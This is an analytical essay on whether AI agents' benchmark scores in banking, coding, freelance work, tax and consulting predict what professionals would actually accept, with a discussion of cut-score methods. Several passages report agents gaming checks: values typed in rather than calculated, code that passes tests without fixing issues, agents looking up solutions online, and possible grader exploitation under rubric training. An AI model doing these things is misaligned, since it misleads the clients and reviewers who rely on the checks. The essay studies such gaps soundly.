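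A longer list of specific critical criteria would make the gate more complete, but the grader would also wrongly reject more good work. At Gandalf's error rates, and if its errors are independent, a flawless workbook's chance of passing would drop from 50% with ten critical criteria to 3% with 50.

Rubric authors also cannot know everything a particular reader wants. In one experiment, Lau and colleagues asked bankers to add relevant professional knowledge and the expected formatting to their requests. Both additions raised the models' scores, which suggests that ordinary requests leave out much of what bankers expect. The benchmark's reviewers came from several banks and tried to capture standards common to all of them, but a real deliverable also has to suit one bank's templates, one managing director's preferences and one client.

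The gate could still be a good predictor of readiness, though not a guarantee, if outputs like Workbook B are rare. They may be, because an agent that gets all the critical points right is probably competent enough to get most of the others right too. But an agent can be strong in one area and weak in another. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of the nine models for "client readiness and presentation", at 63%, but scored only 47% for technical correctness, ten points below GPT-5.4. Its files looked promising, but most of the key values in its financial models were typed in rather than calculated.

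The 63% is the weighted share of presentation criteria that the model met, not the share of its outputs that were ready for a client.

### How far to trust readiness ratings

Readiness ratings are an unreliable standard for judging a gate, because bankers often disagreed. Lau and colleagues counted "light edits" and "sendable as is" as acceptable. The second banker was 3.68 times as likely to find a deliverable acceptable if the first banker had. If 13% of ratings are acceptable overall, the second banker would accept about 35% of the deliverables that the first found acceptable and 10% of the others.

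Bankers also miss faults, as many admitted after the separate comparison of paired deliverables. If the bankers in the readiness study missed faults too, their ratings were too generous, and correcting the ratings would still leave no outputs ready to send.

Overly strict raters would be a bigger problem. Senior bankers routinely comment on drafts, so some raters may have been reluctant to call any draft finished. Lau and colleagues report no ratings of human work on the same scale, so it is unclear how many first drafts by human analysts the raters would have called sendable.

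AI judges differ even more widely about what is ready to send. In *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (Gibert, Despujols and Rochet, 2026), eight AI models graded the same 17 banking slide decks in September 2026. Each model scored every deck out of 100 and rated it as ready to send, needing a round of corrections or not sendable. Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and GPT-6 Luna Pro rated none of the decks ready to send, while the Qwen, GLM and Gemini judges each rated nine or ten ready.

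Claude Opus changed 7 of its 34 verdicts when it graded the same unchanged decks a second time. No bankers rated the decks, so the study does not show which judges were right. Gibert and colleagues recommend having human experts check a sample before anyone relies on the level of an AI judge's scores.

### Why higher scores do not update the finding

Reported scores on BankerToolBench have risen since the original study. The tracking site LLM Stats lists 76.1% for M3, a later model from MiniMax, compared with 58.1% for GPT-5.4 in the study. The two figures are not directly comparable because MiniMax ran M3 in the Claude Code harness and graded the results with its own M2.7 model, while Lau and colleagues used the OpenCode harness and a grader based on Gemini 3 Flash Preview.

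The harness probably explains little of the difference. When Lau and colleagues tried three harnesses, the mean score changed by 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.2 points for GPT-5.2. However, Claude Code was not one of the three.

The choice of grader could matter more. In the slide-deck study, Claude Sonnet gave 17 decks an average score of 75.5, while Qwen gave the same decks 93.4. That 18-point gap is as large as the one between M3 and GPT-5.4. But those judges awarded points on a scale, which leaves more room for leniency than grading each criterion pass or fail.

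Given Gandalf's error rates, GPT-5.4's 58.1% implies that it met about 53% of the criteria. To raise that to 76.1%, a pass-or-fail grader would have to wrongly pass about half of the unmet criteria, even if it never failed a met one. Gandalf wrongly passes fewer than one in five. M3 may therefore be considerably better than GPT-5.4, but confirming this would require grading both models' work the same way.

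Even if the 76.1% is accurate, it is a mean score, so we cannot work out from it how many of M3's outputs are good enough to send. The bankers rated individual files produced by agents running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but none produced by M3.

Training models against rubrics may also change how scores relate to readiness. Lau and colleagues used rubric scores as the reward when training a small model, Qwen 3 4B, on 80 of the tasks. Its score on the other 20 rose from 1% to 13%. They saw no sign that it had learned to exploit the grader, though they could not rule it out. This training rewards a model for meeting the listed criteria but gives no direct reward for avoiding unlisted faults. A trained model might therefore score higher than an untrained one even if bankers find their work equally ready for use.

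The finding that no outputs were sendable applies to two models as of April 2026. Newer models may do better, but to find out, bankers would need to rate those models' work using the same question.

Newer models also rarely scored high on tax work. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tax benchmark, an attempt passes if it scores at least 95%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, at 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 at 9.6%, while GPT-6 Astra's was 4.8%. These are also rubric scores, so they do not measure how many of the passing outputs a tax adviser would send to a client.

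## Does work that passes its checks satisfy clients and colleagues in other professions?

Investment banking agents passed every critical criterion too rarely for anyone to test whether passing predicts acceptance. Programming agents pass their tests far more often, so researchers can collect hundreds of passing outputs and ask professionals to judge them. To measure the gap between passing and acceptance, researchers need to know both whether each output passed and whether a client or colleague would accept it. A low pass rate on a strict rubric doesn't show how a client would react to the outputs that passed.

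### Would maintainers accept code that passes the tests?

Maintainers of open-source software projects review each proposed change (a "pull request", or PR) before merging it into the main version of the code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from such projects, replaces this review with automated tests. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers to review agents' solutions to 95 of the issues, from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects.

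The agents ran on five models from mid-2024 to late 2025:

| Model | Issues solved, according to the tests (out of 95) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (older version) | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 |

The maintainers reviewed these 265 solutions and 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them which were which. They accepted each solution or requested changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. METR treated solutions that failed the tests as rejected.

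On average, the agents passed the tests on 56% of the issues, but the maintainers would have merged their solutions to only about 21%. That is fewer than two in five of the solutions that passed.

The maintainers also turned down 32% of the human solutions, all of which had previously been merged. To allow for this strictness, METR divides the agents' merge rate by 68%, the rate for human solutions. The adjusted merge rate averages just over 30%, about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the agent solutions that pass the tests. The bankers' readiness ratings had no such human baseline.

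The adjustment assumes that whatever led maintainers to reject good human work reduces the acceptance of AI work by the same proportion, which may not be true. The comparison also favours the humans, because their solutions had already been reviewed and revised, while the agents had one attempt and no feedback, and because the maintainers may have recognised some of the merged code. METR therefore does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, and expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems.

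The maintainers also estimated each solution's progress towards being mergeable, and METR tried counting anything above 80% as a success. About 85% of the human solutions met this easier standard. The agents' adjusted success rate was still only about half of their test pass rate, so fussiness about finishing touches does not explain the gap.

Some of the passing solutions did not fix the issue or broke other code, which better tests might have caught. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests did not check. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its merge rate was barely higher, because many of the solutions that now passed the tests failed on code quality. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same test results, but GPT-5 was much weaker on code quality.

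So rising test scores may exaggerate progress as well as ability. METR estimates that the adjusted merge rate rose more slowly than the pass rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year, but the evidence is weak. When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

Maintainers reviewed 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work on only one issue. In this sample, a solution nearly always had to pass the tests to be acceptable to maintainers, but passing was far from enough.

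A sample of 27 issues is small, though, so the true rate could be nearly one in five. OpenAI also found overly strict tests in the same benchmark, and explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not every valid solution. If maintainers would have merged many of the solutions that failed the tests, the gap is smaller than METR's estimate.

METR's study compares a check with a human verdict on the same outputs, so it measures the gap between them directly. Its main weakness is that the newest model it covers is Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may write code that maintainers like better. An earlier METR study covered only 18 tasks and one model, with METR's own staff as reviewers. Their results are not comparable because the human solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines in the earlier study and about 17 in the newer one.

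### Writing maintainers' standards into the gate

One response is to write checks that cover the maintainers' objections. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built this way. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task.

The maintainers divided the criteria into blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it, and non-blockers, such as readability. A solution passes if it meets every blocker. Its score is the weighted share of all criteria it meets, or zero if it fails a blocker.

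A blocker can concern something that no user would notice. In one task, the agent has to create a function named LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning the program prints. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the program's error output. The printed text is the same either way, but if another developer changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. The program would therefore satisfy a client who only runs it but not a colleague who has to maintain it.

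Several of the checks catch problems that ordinary tests miss. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there does not detect the fault. It also limits which files the agent may change and by how much. Before a task enters the benchmark, its author tries to pass it with a deliberately bad solution, as a lazy programmer might, then writes an unusual but valid solution to see whether the rubric wrongly rejects it.

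Lu and colleagues say that "any PR that satisfies these standards would actually be approved". BankerToolBench lacks this premise, and if it is true, passing the gate is enough. Lu and colleagues also tried to fool their own rubrics, which makes the premise more plausible. But the launch results are strict grading, with no separate maintainer verdicts on the solutions that passed, so they do not measure the gap between passing and approval.

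In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest scores, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. On the 50 hardest, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. The best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 3.8%, 16% and 37% on the three sets. Because each set contains the one before it, we can work out roughly how the models did on the easier tasks:

| Model | 50 hardest tasks | Middle 50 | 50 easiest |
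|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | about 55% | about 87% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | about 28% | about 79% |

The calculation assumes that each model used the same reasoning setting throughout. Failing solutions score zero, so a model's pass rate is at least as high as its score. Claude Opus 4.8 therefore cleared every blocker in roughly 87% or more of its attempts at the 50 easiest tasks. If the blockers capture what maintainers want, it could already write mergeable code for many requests, which is hard to guess from the 13.4%.

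Later versions of the benchmark changed the scoring rules, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable. FrontierCode 1.1 gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up a solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Heiner and colleagues note that FrontierCode 2.0 puts more weight on requirements that an agent should infer. All the versions judge only the code, whereas sudo L7 also judges what the agent tells the user.

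### Would a reasonable client accept a freelance project?

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started with rubrics but abandoned them. They found that a deliverable could satisfy a rubric and still fail professional standards, particularly in design and other work where quality is hard to specify. This observation supports the case against checklists, but they do not report how often deliverables failed in this way.

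The Remote Labor Index benchmark contains 240 projects from 23 kinds of freelance work, including architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, who supplied the client's brief, the input files and their own finished work. The projects took them a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and the median price was $200.

Human evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's. They count a project as automated if the agent's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects counted as automated.

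In the Remote Labor Index (RLI), three evaluators judge each project and the majority decides. Scale Labs' leaderboard page for the benchmark gives their agreement as 94.4%. But two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, so the figure was weak evidence of reliability when the benchmark began.

The standard is also stricter than client acceptance. A client who paid $200 for a logo might be happy with one slightly worse than the freelancer's, but that logo could fail under this standard. However, the evaluators are not spending their own money or relying on the work, so they might miss problems that a real client would discover later.

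| Date | Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Best result before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.25% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives Claude Fable 5's result as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. The leaderboard's 15.8% matches 38 successes out of 240, so the evaluators probably finished the remaining projects later.

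Both better models and changes in the testing contributed to the rise. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that agents now get up to 24 hours per project, a graphics processor when they need one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. The budget rose from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5. A second agent also criticises each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it. The Center found that this criticism and revision improved the results, which is relevant to METR's caveat about single attempts.

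A checklist could catch many of the failures at launch. Agents submitted incomplete work in 35.7% of the failed projects and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 17.6%. But the most common problem, at 45.6%, was poor quality, such as childish drawings. A rubric can require a drawing of a house, but it is harder to write a criterion that separates a professional drawing from an amateur one.

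The human verdicts alone do not measure the gap, because no checklist graded the same projects. But the Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge, which opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the agent's. The researchers set its threshold so that it accepted about 3% of the work of four earlier agents, in line with the 3.3% that humans had accepted. They then applied it to two newer models:

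| Model | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the AI judge | Largest possible share of the judge's acceptances that humans shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 44% |

The last column assumes that the judge accepted every project that the humans did. Even then, humans would have rejected about two-thirds of the GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted, and more than half of those by Claude Opus 4.8.

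One of GPT-5.5's projects shows how such mistakes can arise. A client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to see this, and AI agents are still weak at operating such software.

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). An automatic check can therefore rank models well but misjudge how much of their work a client would accept. The failure also shows that evaluators need to recalibrate their graders for new models, because a correction based on last year's error rates can go wrong when the newer work looks more polished.

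### Tax advice that answers only the question asked

Surge AI published *DAYJOB: Tax* on 27 October 2026. In each of its 50 assignments, an agent receives a client's request and a folder of records, with a median of 30 files, and has to produce tax returns, reviews or advice. In one assignment, the client assumes the company operates only in Alabama, but its dispatch log shows crews working in five states.

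In another, Anna was selling her condo and asked whether October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. Sellers can exclude up to $250,000 of gain if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. Anna had moved out in August 2024. The agent correctly told her that either date would qualify but did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027.

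The same rule sets the deadline. If Anna sold at the end of August 2027, the previous five years would begin at the end of August 2022 and include just two years of residence. Each further month of delay would remove a month of residence from that period. A January closing leaves her about seven months to spare, but she needs to know the deadline in case the sale falls through and she has to find another buyer.

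Surge AI compared five attempts by each of two models, which it calls Astra and Opus. Opus identified the deadline in all five attempts and Astra in none. Both would have received full marks under a rubric that covered only Anna's question.

Claude Opus 5.5 found what the client had forgotten to ask in one case, but showed poor judgment in another about retirement accounts. It told a separating couple that they were not legally married and advised them on that basis, without verifying this.

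At the benchmark's 95% pass mark, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 9.2% of attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 10.8%. If every assignment had five attempts, as Anna's did, these rates correspond to 23, 24 and 27 passes out of 250, so their order could easily be due to chance.

An attempt can pass despite the kind of omission the benchmark is meant to expose. On an assignment with 20 or more criteria, it could miss a deadline like Anna's and still pass.

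Surge AI reports only this strict pass rate and gives no separate verdicts from clients or advisers on the same work, so its results do not measure how often work that passes would also satisfy them.

### Consulting reports with two sets of marks

In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) gave three AI research agents 70 management consulting tasks and graded each of the 210 resulting reports in two ways. Automatic checks, about 15 per task, tested for specific facts, figures and features. A former consultant from a leading strategy or accounting firm then scored the report from 0 to 3 on each of five criteria: accurate data, sound analysis, relevance, correct execution and usable format.

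The researchers call a report accepted if it meets three conditions:

- It passes at least 80% of the automatic checks.
- The expert's scores average at least 2.5.
- None of the expert's scores is zero.

Because the five scores are whole numbers, the second condition requires at least 13 of the 15 available points. The researchers also calculate a combined score. If *V* is the percentage of automatic checks passed and *r* is the average expert score, then

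Combined score = 0.5 × *V* + 0.5 × (100 × *r* / 3)

unless the expert gave a zero on any criterion, in which case the combined score is zero. The results, from May 2026, were:

| Agent | Accepted | Mean combined score | Rejected because of a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-deep-research | 15.7% | 61.4 | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro deep-research | 12.9% | 52.6 | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with web search | 12.9% | 38.5 | 41.4% |

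The acceptance rates correspond to 11, 9 and 9 reports out of 70, so the agents were about equally likely to produce an acceptable one. Their mean scores differ mostly because of the zeros. Without the reports that scored zero, the averages are about 68 for o3, 75 for Gemini and 66 for Claude. A firm that reviews every report might prefer Gemini, whose remaining reports scored highest on average, while a firm with little time for checking would have reason to prefer o3.

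Like METR's study, this one has both an automatic and a human verdict on the same outputs. But its acceptance rate combines the two, so that figure alone does not show how many reports passed the automatic checks but failed the expert's conditions. A direct measure would be the share of reports meeting the 80% condition that also met the expert's conditions.

The expert scores, too, only approximate a client's verdict. The experts rated five qualities, and the researchers used a formula to turn the ratings into an acceptance decision. A consultant might reject a report that earned 13 points or use one that earned 12. One expert scored each report, and a second checked those scores without rescoring the report from scratch.

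The tasks also contain deliberate traps, such as tables with inconsistent units or a footnote that contradicts the main text. The researchers argue that real consulting documents are full of such problems. In one task, miscalculating a single revenue figure would commit a packaging company to investing about €4.5 billion on a faulty basis. A company with cleaner documents might see higher acceptance.

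### When professionals compare AI work with human work

The main evidence in AI's favor comes from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office tasks from many professions. Professionals compare an AI deliverable with a human expert's for the same task, without being told which is which, and choose the better one. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval showed AI models "near human parity" in 2025 on tasks such as writing, web search and administration, though the best result on their own benchmark was 2.5%.

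The two results are compatible because they come from different kinds of work. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on all three to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. An agent that writes a good memo from the documents supplied might do much worse if it had to find out which documents matter.

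Preferring an output is also different from accepting it. A manager might prefer the AI's memo to the human's but send neither, or prefer the human's but be willing to send either. If the AI wins half of the comparisons, its memos are about as good as the experts', but whether they are good enough depends on the quality of the experts' memos. Matching human work is strong evidence of acceptability when that work is known to be acceptable to a client, as with the freelancers' projects.

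In GDPval, experts compare AI and human work directly, using the task writers' rubrics as a guide. The resulting win rates do not show whether work that passes a checklist is more likely to be accepted. OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other. The Center for AI Safety notes that OpenAI does not consider this grader a full substitute for experts.

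A more recent result comes from a related benchmark, GDPval-AA v2. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*, a 2026 newsletter item, reports that Claude Opus 5 has an Elo rating of 1861, more than 100 points above Claude Fable 5. Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn the results of paired comparisons into points. If one model leads another by *d* points, its expected share of wins is

Expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

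A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of comparisons. The Remote Labor Index sets its human baseline at 1,000 points, so its Elo ratings can be read as comparisons with professionals. The 1861 rating cannot be converted into a win rate against professionals without a human rating on the same scale.

Professionals' opinions of AI work also appear to be improving across many tasks. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on over 6,000 text-based tasks. In July 2026 they reported that AI had mostly improved steadily across a broad range of work, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. They chose tasks that a language model could attempt, so the finding may not extend to work such as 3D design or animation.

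An organisation can also test agents on its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested agents on jobs that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results by the standards they expect of human colleagues. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%. The people who wrote the rubric would also use the work, so its criteria should be close to what they want. But 65% is a mean score, so it does not show how many of the results the staff could have used unchanged.

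## Where should the line for acceptable work be drawn, and for which use?

To turn scores into a pass rate, someone has to decide how high a score must be to pass. EverydayBench requires 85% and DAYJOB 95%, and moving either line would change how many outputs pass. Examiners, who have long faced the same problem, call the line a cut score and the process of choosing it standard setting.

Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, warn that there is no "true" cut score for experts to discover. Every method relies on judgment, and equally qualified groups will choose different lines. Raising the line fails more people who deserve to pass, while lowering it passes more who deserve to fail, so whoever sets it has to decide which error does more harm. For a pilot's licence, passing an unqualified candidate is obviously worse, but reasonable people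 disagree about which error is worse in a school examination.

### Two ways to choose a pass mark

In the Angoff method, which dates from 1971, judges imagine a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimate the chance that this person would answer each question correctly. Each judge adds up these chances to get the candidate's expected score, and the average of the judges' totals becomes the cut score.

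Bankers could do the same with the merger-model rubric by imagining a workbook that is just good enough to send. Suppose they expect it to meet every critical criterion, 90% of the major ones, 80% of the minor ones and half of the nice-to-have ones. It would earn 100 + 180 + 144 + 20 = 444 of the 520 points, which puts the line at about 85%. Workbook A would pass with 98% even though its balance sheet does not balance, because a workbook can score above the line without meeting every critical criterion, as the bankers expected it to.

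In the contrasting-groups method, judges sort real people or real work into qualified and unqualified without seeing the scores. Analysts then calculate the percentage qualified at each score level, smooth those percentages, and set the passing score where the percentage reaches 50%. Zieky and Perie prefer this method whenever judges can observe a performance or a sample of work, so it suits the files that agents produce.

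The 50% rule assumes that the two errors are equally serious. If passing an unqualified candidate is *k* times as bad as failing a qualified one, the line moves to the score where

Share qualified = *k* / (*k* + 1)

The share is 67% if wrongly passing someone is twice as bad, and 75% if it is three times as bad.

Examiners must also decide whether strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A compensatory rule allows this, while a conjunctive rule requires a pass in every area. In Zieky and Perie's example, the pass marks are 26 in geometry and 30 in algebra, and a student scores 20 and 36. The student passes under a compensatory rule, because the total of 56 equals the combined pass mark, but fails under a conjunctive rule because the geometry score is too low. A score threshold is compensatory and a gate is conjunctive. A Council of Europe text on standard setting lists mixed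 rules as a third common choice. EverydayBench uses a mixed rule, requiring a minimum score on each component as well as overall.

Compensatory rules, which let strong parts offset weak ones, tend to be more reliable because a long test measures more consistently than any of its parts. Under a conjunctive rule, which requires a pass on every part, the least reliable part can decide the result, so grading errors distort that result more than they distort a mean score. But compensation has to make sense for the work. Reading English well does not make up for being unable to speak it, and good charts do not make up for a balance sheet that doesn't balance.

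### How BankerToolBench chose 80%

Lau and colleagues had what the contrasting-groups method needs, because the deliverables in their readiness study had both a rubric score and a banker's rating made without the rubric. They counted a deliverable as acceptable if the banker rated it 4 ("needs light edits") or 5 ("sendable as is"). But they did not look for the score at which half of the deliverables were acceptable. They chose the threshold *T* with the highest relative risk:

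Relative risk = (share acceptable among outputs scoring at least *T*) / (share acceptable among outputs scoring below *T*)

The best threshold was 80%. Outputs scoring above it were 3.35 times as likely to be acceptable as those scoring below it. The equivalent relative risk for two bankers rating the same deliverable was 3.68. Because the two figures are close, the researchers conclude that the threshold can "accurately transform our Scores into a more interpretable Pass Rate".

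Relative risk compares two groups without showing how good either is. A value of 3.35 could mean that 90% of outputs above the threshold are acceptable and 27% of those below it, or 10% and 3%. Lau and colleagues do not report the two shares, but their other figures set a limit. Bankers rated 13% of the deliverables as needing light edits and none as ready to send, so 13% were acceptable overall. Because outputs above the threshold did better than those below it, the share below must be under 13%, and the share above must be less than 3.35 × 13%, or about 44% (45% allowing for rounding). Most outputs that cleared the threshold were therefore not acceptable to the banker who rated them, even when work that needed light edits counted as acceptable.

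The true share is probably lower still. In the main benchmark, 16% of GPT-5.4's outputs and 9% of Claude Opus 4.6's cleared the threshold. If the readiness study used the two models equally and their outputs were typical, about 12.5% of its deliverables were above the line. The figures then imply that bankers accepted about 34% of the outputs above the line and 10% of those below it. Out of 1,000 outputs, that gives:

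| | Acceptable | Not acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 80% or more | 42 | 83 | 125 |
| Scored below 80% | 88 | 787 | 875 |
| Total | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

The threshold passes 125 of the 1,000 deliverables, close to the 130 that are acceptable, because it wrongly passes almost as many as it wrongly rejects. So the researchers' claim may well hold for the overall pass rate of these two models, but it does not hold for individual deliverables. The threshold misjudges 171 of them, while a rule that rejected everything would misjudge only 130.

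The comparison with human raters does not justify the threshold, because bankers predicted one another's ratings poorly. Lau and colleagues note that agreement was "well below 50%" when one rater had chosen one of the better ratings. A score that predicts a banker's rating nearly as well as a second banker does is therefore still a weak guide to whether a particular file is acceptable.

### Where another method would put the line

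The contrasting-groups method would draw a higher line, at the score where half of the outputs are acceptable. Assuming the share of acceptable outputs rises steadily with the score, it reaches 50% only above a score of 80%, if at all. Otherwise, at least half of the outputs scoring above 80% would be acceptable, and at most about 44% are.

Choosing the line with the highest relative risk can favour a low line. Suppose 100 outputs are ranked from highest to lowest score, and bankers accept nine of the top ten, 25 of the next 70 and two of the bottom 20.

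| Where the line goes | Acceptable above | Acceptable below | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the top 10 | 90% | 30% | 3.0 |
| Below the top 80 | 42.5% | 10% | 4.25 |

The lower line has the higher relative risk and works well for identifying very poor work, but most of the outputs above it are unacceptable. The higher line would suit someone who wants the passing outputs to be good.

The 80% threshold also rests on few ratings. If 12.5% of the 172 evaluations were above it, that is about 21, and only about seven of those were acceptable. If the bankers had rated two of those seven unacceptable, the relative risk would have dropped from 3.35 to about 2.4. Zieky and Perie suggest at least 100 judged examples in each category as a reasonable goal. At an acceptance rate of 13%, collecting 100 acceptable examples would take about 770 evaluations.

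Lau and colleagues also used the same ratings to choose the threshold and to measure its relative risk, and they report no test on new ratings. A threshold chosen as the best of several usually performs better on the data used to choose it than on new data. A threshold based on two models' outputs also may not suit the other seven models, or later models, whose faults may be different.

### Why GPT-5.4 passed 16% of tasks under one rule and 2% under the other

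The threshold and the gate gave very different pass rates for the same outputs in April 2026. The threshold figures for the second and third models come from a chart that The Decoder reproduces.

| Model | Mean score | Scored at least 80% | Met every critical criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.1% | 16% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 53.6% | 10% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.2% | 9% | 1% |
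| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.4% | 0% | 0% |

One reason for the gap is that the threshold sets a lower standard than the critical criteria, which list faults that bankers would not let a client see. The researchers in effect calibrated the threshold to "needs light edits", and they take a 4% pass rate to mean that about 4% of a model's deliverables are "nearly good enough to send".

The other reason is that the threshold is compensatory, meaning that points earned on some criteria can offset failures on others. On the merger-model rubric, the ten critical criteria are worth 100 of the 520 points, so a workbook that failed all ten but met every other criterion would score 81% and meet the threshold.

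Even if every GPT-5.4 output that passed all the critical criteria also cleared the threshold, at least 14 of every 16 outputs above the threshold failed a critical criterion. Some of those failures are probably grading errors, and others may have been quick to fix. But by the bankers' definition, an output with a real critical fault is unacceptable to send, so calling all 16 "acceptable" without naming the standard would mislead a client.

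Lau and colleagues ran each task three times. GPT-5.4 cleared the threshold in all three runs on 13% of tasks (pass^3) and in at least one run on 23% (pass@3). It failed all three runs on about 77 of the 100 tasks. If every task had the same 16% chance of success in each run, pass^3 would be only about 0.4%, so the model's successes were concentrated in the same tasks.

That consistency is useful to somebody who can identify the 13 tasks in advance. The researchers regard success in all three runs as necessary for high-stakes work, but requiring three successes does not raise the standard for each one. An agent can succeed every time with workbooks that all need light edits before a banker would send them.

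### When is it worth skipping the check?

A company deciding whether to send an agent's work unchecked can derive its line from costs. Suppose a full check costs $150 and catches every fault, and a faulty output that reaches a client costs $20,000. If a share *p* of outputs is sound, the expected loss from sending one unchecked is (1 − *p*) × $20,000. Skipping the check pays only if that loss is below $150:

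(1 − *p*) × $20,000 < $150, so *p* > 99.25%

The contrasting-groups method uses the same reasoning. Checking a sound output wastes $150. Failing to check a faulty one loses $20,000 but saves the $150, for a net loss of $19,850. The second error is about 132 times as costly as the first, so skipping the check is worthwhile only when the probability that the output is sound exceeds 132/133, or 99.25%.

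The line depends heavily on what a fault costs:

| Cost of a faulty output | Share that must be sound to skip a $150 check |
|---|---|
| $300 | 50% |
| $1,500 | 90% |
| $20,000 | 99.25% |
| $1,000,000 | 99.985% |

The calculation leaves out the cost of repairing the faults the check finds. If each repair cost $500, the line would fall only from 99.25% to about 99.23%. A check that caught just 80% of faults would be worth less, and the line would fall to about 99.06%.

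To show with 95% confidence that an agent is above such a line, with a fault rate below 0.75%, a company would need about 400 randomly chosen outputs in a row without a fault. An agent that did perfectly on all 100 BankerToolBench tasks could still produce faulty work 3% of the time, for an expected loss of $600 per output, four times the price of the check. The readiness study can't show that an agent is above the line either, because the lowest risk a banker could choose was "under 1%", which includes risks that are too high, such as 0.9%.

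A gate that is far too weak to replace the check can still save money if it is used to select which outputs to check. In the earlier example of 100 workbooks, 20 are flawless and 80 have one critical fault. Checking them all costs $15,000, or $750 for each flawless workbook found. A gate with Gandalf's error rates passes ten of the flawless workbooks and eight of the faulty ones. Grading all 100 at $0.50 each and then checking only those 18 costs $2,750, or $275 for each flawless workbook found. The company loses the other ten flawless workbooks, which is tolerable if the agent can try again cheaply.

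Yi and colleagues extend this kind of calculation to a choice between an agent alone, an agent with human feedback, and a human alone. If the better method succeeds with probability *s*₂ at cost *c*₂, and the cheaper one succeeds with probability *s*₁ at cost *c*₁, the better method pays once the job is worth more than

Break-even value = (*c*₂ − *c*₁) / (*s*₂ − *s*₁)

In one paper's simulation, the agent alone is best for low-value jobs, feedback is worth paying for on mid-value jobs, and a human should do the most valuable ones. According to the paper, these boundaries shift with the model, the type of task and the price of labour.

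Their formula treats a failed job as worthless, but some failures also do damage, so a small job can need as much care as a large one. Adding the expected cost of that damage to the value of the job accounts for this. For example, a round of feedback that pays for itself only on jobs worth more than $88 would also pay on a $30 job if failure would cost a further $100.

### A different line for drafts

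Someone who plans to revise the work needs much less from it. The readiness study asked bankers, "would you start from scratch or work from the AI's output?" In 69% of evaluations, they chose to work from the output.

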